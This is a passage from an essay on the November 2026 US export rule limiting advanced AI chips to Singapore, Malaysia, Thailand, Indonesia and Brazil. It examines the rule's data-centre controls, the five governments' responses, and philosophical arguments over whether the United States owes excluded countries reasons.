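|---|---|---|
| Countries facing new limits | About 150 in Tier 2 | Five, plus any that the Commerce Secretary adds |
| National cap | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | None |
| Small purchases | About 1,700 H100s a year per company without a licence | No allowance mentioned |
| Companies with better treatment | Those based in the United States and 18 partners | Those based in the United States |
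| What a government could do to improve its position | Give assurances and have its cap raised by up to 100% | Nothing specified |

The new rule is clearly more generous for most countries. The comparison is harder for the five listed countries, which no longer face a cap but may need a licence for much smaller orders. A Thai university could have bought 100 H100s with a certificate under the diffusion rule, but may now have to apply for a licence.

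BIS also gave the Commerce Secretary the power to add other countries to the list, in consultation with either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The country being added need not take part. BIS did not describe a procedure for taking a country off the list, though it could presumably remove one by amending the rule.

BIS also warned every country, listed or not, that it will watch for those that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". BIS could also impose export bans on the foreign companies involved. Import restrictions would affect much more than chips. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has put his country's exports to the United States at 100 billion ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM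 Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

Eighteen months earlier, BIS had complained about a rule that downgraded dozens of countries. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because the diffusion rule put countries in the second tier from the start, whatever their governments had done, whereas the new threat is aimed at governments that let smuggling happen. Those governments also have some idea of how to avoid the penalty, but BIS does not explain in its summary what it means to tolerate evasion. A government may know about a smuggling ring and look away, or it may have 20 customs officers who can't tell one server from another. Only the first should count as tolerance, but both would look much the same to US officials if chips kept turning up in China.

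### The data-centre control

The other main part of the rule applies in every country. It sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for computing power rented to companies based in China, another D:5 country or Macau. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre it is supplying will exceed the threshold, and BIS will decide these applications case by case.

BIS anticipated that operators would try to stay below the threshold by splitting up their business. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked to share resources and work as a single system. If an operator has three linked sites in Johor and each rents 5 million TPP to Chinese customers, or about 316 H100s' worth, each site is well below the limit, but together they reach 15 million TPP and need a licence.

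US export law often exempts foreign-made products if American parts make up only a small share of their value. BIS removed this exemption where someone in the supply chain knows that a product is going to a prohibited use, so in those cases a covered chip stays controlled even inside a foreign-made server.

The control has one large exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security.

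Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, or until 17 February 2027 by a simple count. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also warned that BIS had made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind. BIS had twice said that renting out computing power was not an export. An operator in Malaysia could have built its business on that advice, and might reasonably feel unfairly treated if officials now held its past sales against it.

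The rule also affects chip designers in the five countries. Factories presume that an advanced chip is a controlled one, and BIS has reduced the number of ways to overcome that presumption for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. Because Singapore is on the list, a Singaporean company designing an advanced processor for a purpose other than AI may find it harder to get the chip made.

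### What BIS told the five governments

BIS says it named the five countries because of the risk of diversion, but it calls that risk "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" in the background section. A risk can be higher than normal and still be small enough to accept, so a government trying to get off the list would want to know which standard it had to meet.

BIS also gave the same reason for listing all five countries, although they are not very similar. Singapore, for example, is a trading hub with a strict legal system, while Brazil is a large economy on the other side of the world. Lucas (2026), in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*, noted that Brazil was the only Latin American country on the list. The Brazilian Report, in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), complained that the rule "never explains why".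 It guessed that the reason was a data-centre project being built for TikTok at the port of Pecém, in the north-east.

This may be right, but it does not fit well with the rest of the rule. TikTok's main product is a recommender system, and BIS had just exempted commercial recommender systems from the data-centre control because they posed less of a threat. Perhaps officials feared that the chips would be used for other work, or perhaps they had a different concern. Washington has not said what its concern was, so Brazilians have to guess, and their government cannot easily offer reassurance.

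The Malaysian government seems to have had little official information at first. On 18 November, two days after BIS released the rule and a day before it took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was still asking the US embassy and trade officials how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that sell services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he would notify the country's 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. The Americans may have given private warnings, but a minister they had properly consulted would not normally talk this way.

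Two of the governments had also been asking the United States for evidence. Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations of suspected chip smuggling, despite repeated requests (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Malaysia asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's chip buyers so that it could enforce the controls, according to The Straits Times.

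These requests show how giving reasons can help with enforcement. The United States wants the five governments to catch smugglers, and they could do so more easily if they knew which companies and shipments it suspected. It may have good grounds for withholding some of this information, such as protecting an intelligence source or a criminal case. But it is awkward for the United States to threaten countries for tolerating evasion when it is slow to tell them whom it suspects.

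### How the five governments responded

None of the five refused to cooperate with the new rule, and most of them said first that they were studying it.

Singapore responded fastest and has made the most progress. In a joint statement reported by AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two of its ministries said they were examining the details. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) reports that the government also called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. The remark was aimed at cases such as Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that is suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China and denies wrongdoing.

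On 17 November, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said that Singapore would work to make sure legitimate businesses kept "trusted access" to AI infrastructure. She asked for an arrangement that would let honest buyers through, but did not demand that BIS take Singapore off the list or justify putting it there.

Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce, the same day, and they agreed to work out practical arrangements for Singapore users to keep their access. CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026) reports the agreement, though its title slightly overstates it, since the arrangements had yet to be worked out. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, then offered to facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore use their chips. CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are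 deployed* (2026) reports him as saying that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore are transshipped elsewhere, and that his country could manage the impact of tighter rules.

Two weeks later, the State Department praised Singapore, which was still on the list of countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, cited its record of protecting sensitive technology and said that he wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to The Business Times' *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation* (2026). *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) also reported that Washington regarded the country as a benchmark.

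Both assessments could be true. A busy port may attract smugglers even if its government is honest and competent. But if that is what BIS means by risk, Singapore cannot get off the list by cooperating, because it already cooperates and cannot stop being a trading hub. Its only option would be the kind of special arrangement Teo asked for. Or the Commerce and State Departments may see Singapore differently, in which case it matters a great deal which of them decides.

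Malaysia has more to lose. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and Johari's first response was to tell operators to comply, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported. His ministry had already begun checking with customs whether companies had re-exported chips.

Anwar took a firmer line in parliament on 1 December. He said Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would reject any that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told Trump this in person at a summit in Manila, as well as the US secretary of state and trade representative, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

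The condition Anwar described differs from the rule, however. He said that chips produced in Malaysia by American companies must go only to the United States. The new licence requirement covers advanced chips going to Malaysia, and BIS's summary has nothing about where Malaysian factories must send their output. Anwar may have been referring to a separate demand in trade negotiations, since he said the condition was subject to existing agreements. He may also have misunderstood the rule, which is plausible because his trade minister had been asking for clarification two weeks earlier. Either way, Malaysians will find it hard to judge whether their government is getting a good deal when its account of the terms does not match the published ones.

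Thailand objected the least. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was "prepared" for the rule and did not want the country to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. She promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect operations and investment. Indonesia was put on the list even though, as Ang noted, its officials had raided the local office of Megaspeed earlier in the year as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI.

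Jornal de Brasília reported in *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) that Brazil's government under President Lula had begun assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports.

Anwar said on 6 December that Malaysia's government was "still negotiating" and that the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers. He had sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the consequences. He had also discussed the restrictions with Wong and hoped to raise them with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, because a common position among the countries of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, would strengthen their case.

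Four of the five named countries belong to ASEAN, which could give them more weight together than alone, but they may struggle to agree on what to ask for. Singapore has made good progress toward its own arrangement with Washington and might not want to risk it for the sake of Chinese investors in Malaysia. Brazil is not in ASEAN and would have to make its case separately.

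## The view that excluded countries are owed nothing

Brazilian journalists complained that BIS never explained why it had put their country on the November 2026 list. A defender of the United States could answer that BIS didn't have to. On this view, an explanation may be courteous and may even help catch smugglers, but the United States does not wrong a country by withholding one. It also doesn't owe the country an appeal or a path to better access.

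There are three main arguments for this view. They start from different premises, so one could fail without the others failing too.

### A state may decline to sell

The simplest argument treats the United States as a seller:

1. A buyer has no right to someone else's goods just because it is willing to pay for them.
2. A state that declines to sell therefore takes nothing the buyer had a right to.
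3. A state owes an explanation only to those from whom it takes something they had a right to.
4. So it owes no explanation to a country it declines to supply.

People accept this reasoning in everyday life. A homeowner who turns down an offer doesn't have to tell the bidder why. *The Democratic Case for Open Borders*, a chapter on immigration, considers a similar analogy between a state's claim to keep people out and an owner's claim to her land.

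The comparison is not exact, because Nvidia, not the US government, owns the chips and would willingly sell them. The government is more like a town council that forbids the homeowner to sell to outsiders. A defender can reply that this gives Nvidia grounds for complaint, but not the buyer. Nvidia is an American company that can lobby Congress and sue in American courts. If Americans may decide through their government what their companies export, the foreign buyer had no right to the opportunity it lost.

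Fernando Tesón, a law professor, would reject the argument at the start. His *Why Free Trade Is Required by Justice* (2011) argues that any plausible theory of justice requires free trade, partly because trade helps the poor. But he mainly objected to protectionism, in which a state shelters its own producers from competition. Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales, so they are mostly not protectionist. The exemption for American-owned data centres in the five listed countries is harder to defend against his objection, since it helps American cloud companies compete.

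The third premise is also open to doubt. An employer who rejects a job applicant takes nothing from her, but many people think she deserves to know why, at least if she got as far as the final interview. A defender of the premise would have to say that giving her a reason is good manners and not a duty.

### A government answers to its own citizens

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel provided the basis for another argument in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), which is about economic inequality between countries. He thought that citizens have a dual role in their own state. They must obey its laws, and the state makes those laws in their name. Citizens therefore share responsibility for the laws, and can ask why they should accept the inequalities that result. Applied to chips, the argument runs:

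1. A government owes a justification for its laws to the people who must obey them and in whose name it makes them.
2. The US government does not make export controls in the name of Malaysians, or ask Malaysians to accept them.
3. So it does not owe Malaysians a justification for its export controls.

Nagel applied this reasoning to immigration rules, which a state enforces against foreigners without claiming to act in their name. "Since no acceptance is demanded of them, no justification is required," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (Abizadeh 2007). He thought it enough that the rules "do not violate their prepolitical human rights", meaning the rights people have whatever state they live in. According to *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of class notes from Pomona College, Nagel would give the same answer if a government stopped a foreigner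 from selling goods to willing buyers across the border. A foreigner who wants to buy chips seems to be in much the same position.

Nagel also held that people have no duty to enter the kind of relationship that creates duties of justice, and he doubted that international trade rules were enough to create such a relationship. This supports the argument about declining to sell, because even if trading with Malaysia did create duties, the United States could still choose not to trade.

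Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, thought Nagel's principle perversely let a government escape the demands of justice by ruling through force alone and never claiming to act for its subjects. He pointed out that the closer a tyrant came to enslaving people, the less anyone could call his rule unjust. Nagel had tried to avoid this result for colonial rule by arguing that colonial governments did, in a sense, act in the name of their subjects, but that argument doesn't apply to a tyrant who makes no such claim.

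A defender of chip controls can reply, fairly convincingly, that Washington does not rule Malaysia and that basic human rights still protect Malaysians from serious abuse. But this reply makes Nagel's position less clear-cut. *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* (2016) notes that he wavered between saying that outsiders are owed no justification and saying that respect for their basic rights is justification enough. On the second reading, the United States does owe outsiders a justification, though a refusal to sell chips would normally be justified because it would respect their basic rights.

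The same paper makes a more damaging objection to the first premise. Suppose a corporation causes serious harm, and some of the victims are its own employees. The employees share some responsibility for what the corporation does, but that hardly gives them a better claim to compensation than the other victims. If anything, the outsiders' claim seems more urgent. The defender's best response is that refusing to sell chips is not a harm of this kind, because it takes nothing from anyone. Nagel's argument then depends on the argument about declining to sell.

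Nagel's argument also works better against a demand for equal access than against a demand for reasons. He denied that a state must show outsiders that it has given their interests equal consideration. BIS could tell Malaysia that it suspects three companies in Johor of reselling servers, and it would not need to show that it had given Malaysia's interests equal consideration. Someone could therefore agree with Nagel about justice and still think that BIS should give Malaysia this reason.

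### Security decisions need speed, secrecy and discretion

The last argument can grant that a state should normally explain itself to foreigners:

1. Chip controls work only if officials can act before smugglers adapt, often on information they cannot reveal.
2. Advance notice, full reasons and appeals would give smugglers both time and information.
3. A state has no duty to follow a procedure that would defeat the purpose of a legitimate decision.
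4. So it has no duty to give excluded countries notice, full reasons or an appeal.

Speed might matter because a comment period before the November 2026 rule took effect would have given a smuggler in Singapore two months to stock up on chips. Discretion also matters because, if BIS published a checklist for getting off the list, a government could pass the required laws without enforcing them, and BIS would have trouble keeping it on the list.

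These are good reasons for acting first, but they don't justify permanent silence. BIS could explain a listing a month later without helping anyone stock up. It could also keep an informant's name secret while telling Malaysia whether it must reduce its diversion risk to a normal level or only to an acceptable one. How much secrecy officials need in practice is a factual question. The argument supports giving delayed and incomplete reasons better than it supports giving none. It is stronger against allowing appeals, which could delay urgent decisions for months.

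### Preventing without coercing

In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), the British political theorist David Miller distinguished between coercing people, which means forcing them to do a particular thing, and preventing them from doing one thing while leaving them other options. He concluded that border controls may restrict foreigners' freedom but do not entitle them to a democratic say in the rules. A similar argument could answer the objection that chip controls coerce foreigners and that anyone who coerces people owes them a justification.

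*Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (Abizadeh 2010) describes one of Miller's examples, in which Jane tells her partner Peter that she won't go with him to a certain Thai restaurant but will go with him to any other. Peter has lost an option, but Jane has not coerced him.

Under the November 2026 rule, a university in Bangkok that wants 100 H100s can't get them without a licence. It can still apply for one, rent time from an American-owned data centre, buy weaker chips or spend the money on something else. Nobody is forcing it to do anything in particular, so in Miller's terms this is prevention. BIS's warning to governments that "tolerate evasion" looks much more like coercion, because BIS is threatening them with import restrictions to make them police their own companies.

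Abizadeh replied by changing the example so that Jane threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he goes to the Thai restaurant. Peter can still eat anywhere else, but Jane has clearly coerced him. States back their laws with threats of this sort, so Abizadeh thought that preventive laws could be coercive too. He also noted that Miller had himself written in 1989 that a law coerces people if its threat changes their behaviour, even if they never suffer the penalty.

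Abizadeh seems right about threats of force, but when BIS refuses a licence, it is the supplier who faces such a threat, not the university in Bangkok, because the supplier would break US law by shipping the chips anyway. The argument that the controls demand obedience from foreigners is strongest for those who already hold chips.

Even if Miller is right, he does not show that excluded countries are owed nothing. He was arguing against a right to take part in making the rules, and hardly anyone thinks Malaysians should vote on US export regulations. Asking to be told the reason for a decision is a much smaller demand.

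### What the view still concedes

A defender of this view can accept several duties to foreigners, such as the humanitarian duty to help people in desperate need. But a duty to help a country through an epidemic does not require selling it H100s, because the United States could instead send doctors and vaccines, or let the country's hospitals use an American model over the internet.

The United States must also keep its promises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls did not extend his theory of economic justice beyond the state, but he still thought that states should agree to deal fairly with one another, under principles much like those of existing international law. Keeping treaties is one of the most basic of these principles. If the United States promised the UAE chips in return for data centres in the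 United States, and the UAE built them, the United States could not then cut off the chips without good reason. A contract between companies gives weaker protection, because the US government is not a party to it.

The view has more difficulty with honesty. It allows BIS to give no reasons for excluding a country, but it would be odd if it also allowed BIS to lie about them. If officials listed Brazil to gain leverage in trade talks and then said the reason was chip diversion, Brazil could fairly complain. Unfortunately, if officials have to be honest but don't have to explain themselves, they have a good reason to keep quiet.

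Refusing to supply a country is also different from publicly accusing it. BIS declined to supply Malaysia and also announced that the country posed an unacceptable risk of diversion, an announcement that lenders and investors can read. Johari, the trade minister, said that Malaysia had received no evidence of data-centre tenants illegally re-exporting chips, and that the authorities could not "simply accuse" companies, AsiaOne reported. A defender of this view who takes honesty seriously should probably accept that BIS needs good grounds for a public accusation, even if it needs none for a refusal. It takes little further argument to conclude that BIS should share some of those grounds with the country it accuses.

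### A country that never had access, and one that lost it

The view is most convincing for a country that never had the chips. The Central African Republic nearly fits that description. It faces a presumption of denial because it is in D:5, and it had presumably built little or nothing that depended on advanced AI chips before the controls reached it in 2023. The United States has taken nothing from it and broken no promise to it.

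Still, the result is uncomfortable because the country is on the list under an arms embargo that may have nothing to do with AI, and on this view it cannot even ask whether the list makes sense for chips. A defender would say that aid policy, not export controls, should address the country's poverty.

Malaysia is a much harder case. Most buyers there could get advanced chips without a licence until November 2026, and the country built an industry on that basis. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved 86 data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), or 35.2% of all the investment it approved, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A property consultant in Johor said projects relying heavily on Chinese customers might now struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said up to half of the future capacity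 signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

Even here, defenders of the argument about declining to sell can reply that a café that opens next to a factory has no claim against the factory for closing, however much the owner spent on the kitchen. The factory would owe the café something only if it had promised to stay, or had at least encouraged the owner to count on its staying.

The United States gave investors some encouragement through its earlier advice on renting out computing power and by dropping the diffusion rule's caps. But investors also had plenty of warning from the tightening of the controls in 2023 and the July 2025 press reports about restrictions on Malaysia. An investor who started building in 2022 therefore has a better complaint than one who started in 2026. Some of the later building was also openly speculative. Mustaffa's source said operators had reserved large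 amounts of electricity, half of it for Chinese clients, because the profit could outweigh the penalty for not using it.

The earlier investors seem to be owed something, most obviously time to adjust. BIS partly accepted this. Besides the 90 days for data centres that already served Chinese companies, it allowed a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way, as Morrison Foerster notes. An operator with a finished building and chips ordered but not yet shipped got no such grace period and has to apply for a licence. It would also need to know what BIS objects to before it could decide whether to find new customers or sell the building. The investors' reliance therefore supports giving them reasons as well as time, which the view that countries are owed nothing can explain only by stretching the idea of a promise.

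### When the seller has hardly any competitors

A homeowner can refuse to sell without explanation partly because the buyer can look for another house. The United States claims authority over nearly every advanced chip in the world, so a country it refuses cannot easily buy elsewhere. According to The Straits Times, Anwar said that Malaysia had "no other choice" but to accept American conditions on American chip factories if it wanted to advance its electronics industry. He was talking about factories rather than licences to buy chips, but the dependence is similar.

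This objection is serious because Miller's own distinction allows for it. He and Abizadeh agree that prevention violates people's autonomy if it leaves them without an adequate range of valuable options. For example, the owner of the only well in a desert cannot justify refusing water to a thirsty traveller on the grounds that the traveller is free to do other things.

The best reply is that advanced chips are not a necessity like water. Miller's test concerns a person's options in general, not the number of chip suppliers. A country without its own advanced chips can still run schools and hospitals, grow its economy, and use AI models over the internet. The five listed countries can also get chips with a licence.

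A defender can add that Americans created much of what they are withholding. Robert Nozick similarly argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a researcher who invents a drug and keeps it to herself leaves patients no worse off than if she had never invented it. This argument works for Nvidia's designs, but not for everything that US law controls. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, using Dutch machines among others, and it might be willing to make chips designed outside the United States for Malaysian buyers. When Washington forbids that because the factory also uses some American equipment, it is withholding other people's work as well as Americans' work.

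The reply about options is therefore the better one, but it could weaken with time. A country can manage today without large clusters of its own. If its hospitals, banks and tax office came to depend on AI that ran only on chips Washington could withhold, the country would be much closer to the position of the traveller at the well.

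## The view that reasons are owed because the controls are power over foreigners

The United States keeps its say over AI chips long after they are sold, unlike a homeowner who sells her house. A Malaysian company that bought its chips in 2025, and wants nothing more from America, still needs American permission to do certain things with them. The analogy with a seller who may refuse to sell is therefore of little help. Several philosophers hold that anyone who gives people orders backed by threats owes them a justification, even if they are foreigners.

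### Three versions of the principle

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, the article to which Miller was replying, started from the value of personal autonomy, as the philosopher Joseph Raz understood it. On Raz's account, people run their own lives only if they can form plans, have an adequate range of valuable options, and are independent, meaning that nobody else imposes their will on them through coercion or manipulation. A threat always damages a person's independence, even if it leaves her with plenty of options. Abizadeh concluded that a state must either stop coercing people or justify the coercion to them. Because states use force against foreigners at the border, he argued, they must justify their border rules to foreigners too.

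Abizadeh distinguished a liberal idea of justification from a democratic one. For a liberal, it is enough that a justification exists that respects everyone's interests and their status as free and equal. For a democrat, the people under a rule must take part in making it. An enlightened autocrat could meet the liberal standard but not the democratic one. Abizadeh was arguing as a democrat, so he wanted foreigners to have a say in border policy, which is much more than being given an explanation.

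Abizadeh took the principle from Michael Blake, who used it to reach a more modest conclusion. In *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, Blake (2001) tried to explain why liberals may care about economic inequality between citizens without applying the same standard across the world. He argued that citizens are all subject to their state's whole network of coercive law, including the tax and property laws that largely settle who gets what, so the state has to justify their relative shares to them. Foreigners are outside that network and have no such claim to equality, though a state that coerces them in some other way still needs a justification suited to that kind of coercion. On this view, BIS could owe a Malaysian company a good reason for its commands without owing Malaysia as many chips as Japan gets.

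The philosopher Rainer Forst relies less on coercion. In *The Right to Justification* (2012), he argues that every person has a basic right to reasons for the rules she lives under, simply because she can give and ask for reasons. These reasons must be general, so that everyone subject to the rule could accept them. They must also be reciprocal, so that nobody claims a privilege she denies to others or assumes that others share her values.

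Reciprocity is an awkward test for a country that claims authority over goods made abroad. In October 2025, China announced that it would require licences for some foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, and American officials objected strongly. They can defend their own claim over Taiwanese chips only by citing a relevant difference, such as the danger of the end use, and they would have to accept the same reason from China where it applied. The exemption for American-owned data centres fails the test if its purpose is commercial, since Washington would be unlikely to accept a Malaysian rule that favoured Malaysian companies in Texas.

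### A company in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 1,000 H100s in 2025, when it did not need a licence, and installed them in Johor. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, but US law covers them under the foreign direct product rule. After the November 2026 rule, the company has several plans to consider.

The Malaysian company could sell 200 of the chips to the data centre next door. The sale needs a licence if the neighbour is Malaysian-owned, but not if it is American-owned and the seller files the required reports. The company could instead move the chips to its own site in Indonesia, but BIS would call that a re-export, which also needs a licence. Or it could leave the chips where they are and rent 800 of them to a Chinese company for training models. That comes to 12.6 million TPP, just over the threshold. The Malaysian company would need a licence even though no chip had moved, because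 BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) counts a change of use as a transfer.

The penalties for not asking are severe. Under the U.S. Code, a court can fine anyone who wilfully breaks the rules up to $1 million and imprison them for up to 20 years. There are also administrative fines, which the University of Rochester says can reach $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. If the company sold its 200 chips for $5 million without a licence, it could be fined $10 million. It could also lose its export privileges, which would bar it from any transaction under the regulations and make it unlawful for other businesses to deal with it in such transactions. For a data centre that depends on American chips, this might be worse than the fine.

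BIS openly addresses its orders to foreigners. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* describes the regulations as controlling exports, re-exports and in-country transfers "by U.S. and foreign persons".

Do these orders coerce the company in Abizadeh's sense? He set four conditions for a coercive threat:

1. Someone announces a consequence for doing a certain thing.
2. The person threatened believes she would be worse off if she did it and suffered the consequence.
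3. The threatener makes the threat because it gives her a reason not to act.
4. She believes that the threatener can carry out the threat and intends to.

If the consequence also involves physical force against her, she is subject to coercion.

The first three conditions are easy to meet, because US law announces the penalties publicly, no manager wants them, and they exist to deter. The fourth is less certain. A manager who never leaves Malaysia may doubt that she will ever go to an American prison, since her own government would have to hand her over, though she could risk arrest if she travelled to some other countries. The loss of export privileges is a more believable threat because BIS can impose it without arresting anyone, but it doesn't involve physical force. Abizadeh allowed that other threats might count as coercion, especially if they leave people without adequate options. His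 argument still fits the manager better than the company, because a company can't be imprisoned.

### Whether the United States asks outsiders to obey

Nagel's argument needed the premise that the United States does not make its export controls in the name of Malaysians or ask Malaysians to accept them. The second part of this premise looks false for the company in Johor, which has to apply to the US government before selling its own property to its neighbour.

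A defender of Nagel could reply that the US government wants Malaysians to comply with the rule but doesn't care whether they accept it as their own, so it still doesn't act in their name. This reply supports Nagel's conclusion about equality, but not the conclusion that foreigners need no justification at all. A Malaysian tourist in Texas also has to obey laws that nobody made in his name. He can't demand an equal share of Texan wealth, but if the police arrest him, they have to tell him why, and he gets a hearing. Having to obey seems to be enough to entitle him to that. The company in Johor has, if anything, a stronger complaint, because it never entered the United States.

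*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* objects to Abizadeh on different grounds, arguing that a state owes democratic legitimation only to people who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to its coercion. The company may seem to meet neither condition. It chose to buy chips that US law covered, much as someone might buy a flat knowing that the lease bans subletting, and it can escape the coercion by getting rid of them.

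But BIS added the new licence requirements after the company had bought the chips. The company now also needs a licence to get rid of the chips, unless it sells them to an American-owned competitor. The objection is much stronger against a company that buys its chips in 2027, knowing the conditions, although even that company cannot know what conditions BIS will add later.

The comparison with a lease also fails for chips that no American company sold. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, it warned that using certain Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend line among them, risked violating US export controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges among the possible penalties. BIS presumably thought that US technology had gone into those chips too. A Malaysian company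 that bought a Huawei chip to avoid American conditions could still risk American penalties.

### Refusing to sell is different

None of this shows that the United States owes anything to a company that has no chips. If BIS stops a Taiwanese supplier from shipping to the university in Bangkok, the supplier is owed reasons under the coercion principle, but the university that wanted the chips is not.

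The distinction is not perfectly clean, because the criminal penalties also cover people who conspire in a violation or aid and abet it. If the university persuaded a reseller to ship without a licence, its staff could be breaking US law too. This makes the chip controls look less like Miller's restaurant example, in which Jane only declines to go to the Thai restaurant with Peter. She does not threaten to have anyone else imprisoned for taking him there, or Peter himself for helping to arrange the trip.

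Still, the university can obey by doing nothing, and its real objection is that it has no chips. Justifying the ban on smuggling would not answer that objection, because the university could accept that BIS may punish smugglers and still think it should have got its licence.

The principle therefore ranks complaints in an odd order. A Malaysian company with 1,000 H100s has a strong claim to reasons, while a research institute in the Central African Republic with no chips and little hope of getting any has a weak one. Anyone who thinks the institute's complaint is more serious needs an argument based on how exclusion affects the institute.

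### Power that nobody checks

Some philosophers doubt that coercion is the right thing to look for. Blanco Brotons, in *Coercion and the Limits of Justice*, rejects Nagel and Blake's use of coercion to confine claims of economic equality to the state. A rival idea is domination, which comes from the republican tradition in political thought (unrelated to the American party). One person dominates another if she can interfere in the other's choices and nobody checks how she uses that power, even if she never uses it. The standard example is a slave who does as he pleases, but only because his kind master lets him.

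Abizadeh noted that this idea closely resembles his own condition of independence. But he was concerned with rules and threats already in place, while a republican also worries about what the powerful party could do next.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit did much to revive the idea, and he applied it to relations between states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). His later paper *The Globalized Republican Ideal* described the goal as a world in which states do not dominate their own people, and no other state, international agency or multinational corporation does either.

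Poland is a good test of this view. Its companies lost their unlimited access on paper in January 2025 and later got it back, and as far as anyone outside Washington can tell, Poland did nothing to cause either change. Hardly any of those companies now notice any American orders. But the Commerce Secretary could add Poland to the list after consulting one colleague, and BIS maintains in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) that it can change such controls without prior notice or comment. On Pettit's account, Poland's position on chips looks rather like that of the slave with the kind master.

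People in this position tend to watch the powerful party's mood and adjust before anyone tells them to. On 12 November 2026, a few days before BIS released its rule, the Malaysian government said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of advanced chips, as 박 reported in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (2026). The law may be a good idea in itself, since Malaysia has its own reasons to dislike smuggling. But it is hard to know whether, or when, Malaysia would have considered it if Washington had not been watching.

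A government subject to the controls cannot always tell whose goodwill it depends on. Singapore has been negotiating with an under secretary at the Commerce Department, which issued the rule. But according to the press release from BIS (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so persuading the under secretary may not be enough.

A defender of the United States can object that the power to withhold goods is not a power to interfere. A baker, for example, does not dominate his neighbors by deciding whether to open the shop. Pettit allowed for exceptions, such as a pharmacist who refuses, for no good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine, which he counted as interference in *Republicanism* (1997). Few countries need chips that urgently today, and BIS would say that it has a good reason. The domination argument is therefore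 much weaker for a plain refusal to sell than for power over chips that companies already own, or for the threat of import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

### Whether a rule or a deal leaves a country more exposed

Since 2025, the United States has tried both published rules and private deals. A published rule might leave a country less exposed to American power. Under the diffusion rule, a Swiss official could have looked up the national cap, seen how much of it sellers had used, and known how BIS would treat the next application. If BIS had treated Switzerland worse than Israel, anyone could have seen it. The private deals with Gulf states gave outsiders much less information.

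Published rules make a power easier to predict and live with, but they don't by themselves give the people subject to that power a way to check it. BIS still wrote the rules, could have changed the partner list whenever it liked, and set no caps for the years after 2027.

Even dropping a rule can leave people unsure what the regulations require. Holland & Knight (2026) explained that the doubt about sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries arose because the diffusion rule had moved that licence requirement to a new place in the regulations. In September 2025, BIS issued another rule, which extended controls to affiliates of companies on certain restricted lists. It suspended that rule in November for a year, then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. An affected company cannot tell from the rule's text whether it will apply in February 2027.

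Published regulations can also contain a power to give private orders. BIS's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) covers cases where BIS tells a particular company that it needs a licence under certain controls, mainly those on weapons programmes. If the goods are already on their way, the company has to stop the shipment until it gets the licence.

One advantage of a deal over the diffusion rule is that the other government has to agree to it. The UAE could have refused, and the United States would lose promised investment if it broke its word. This check on American power is weaker than it looks, because the UAE agreed to build or finance large data centres in the United States, where American officials could easily act against them. If relations worsened, the UAE might have more to lose than it did before the deal.

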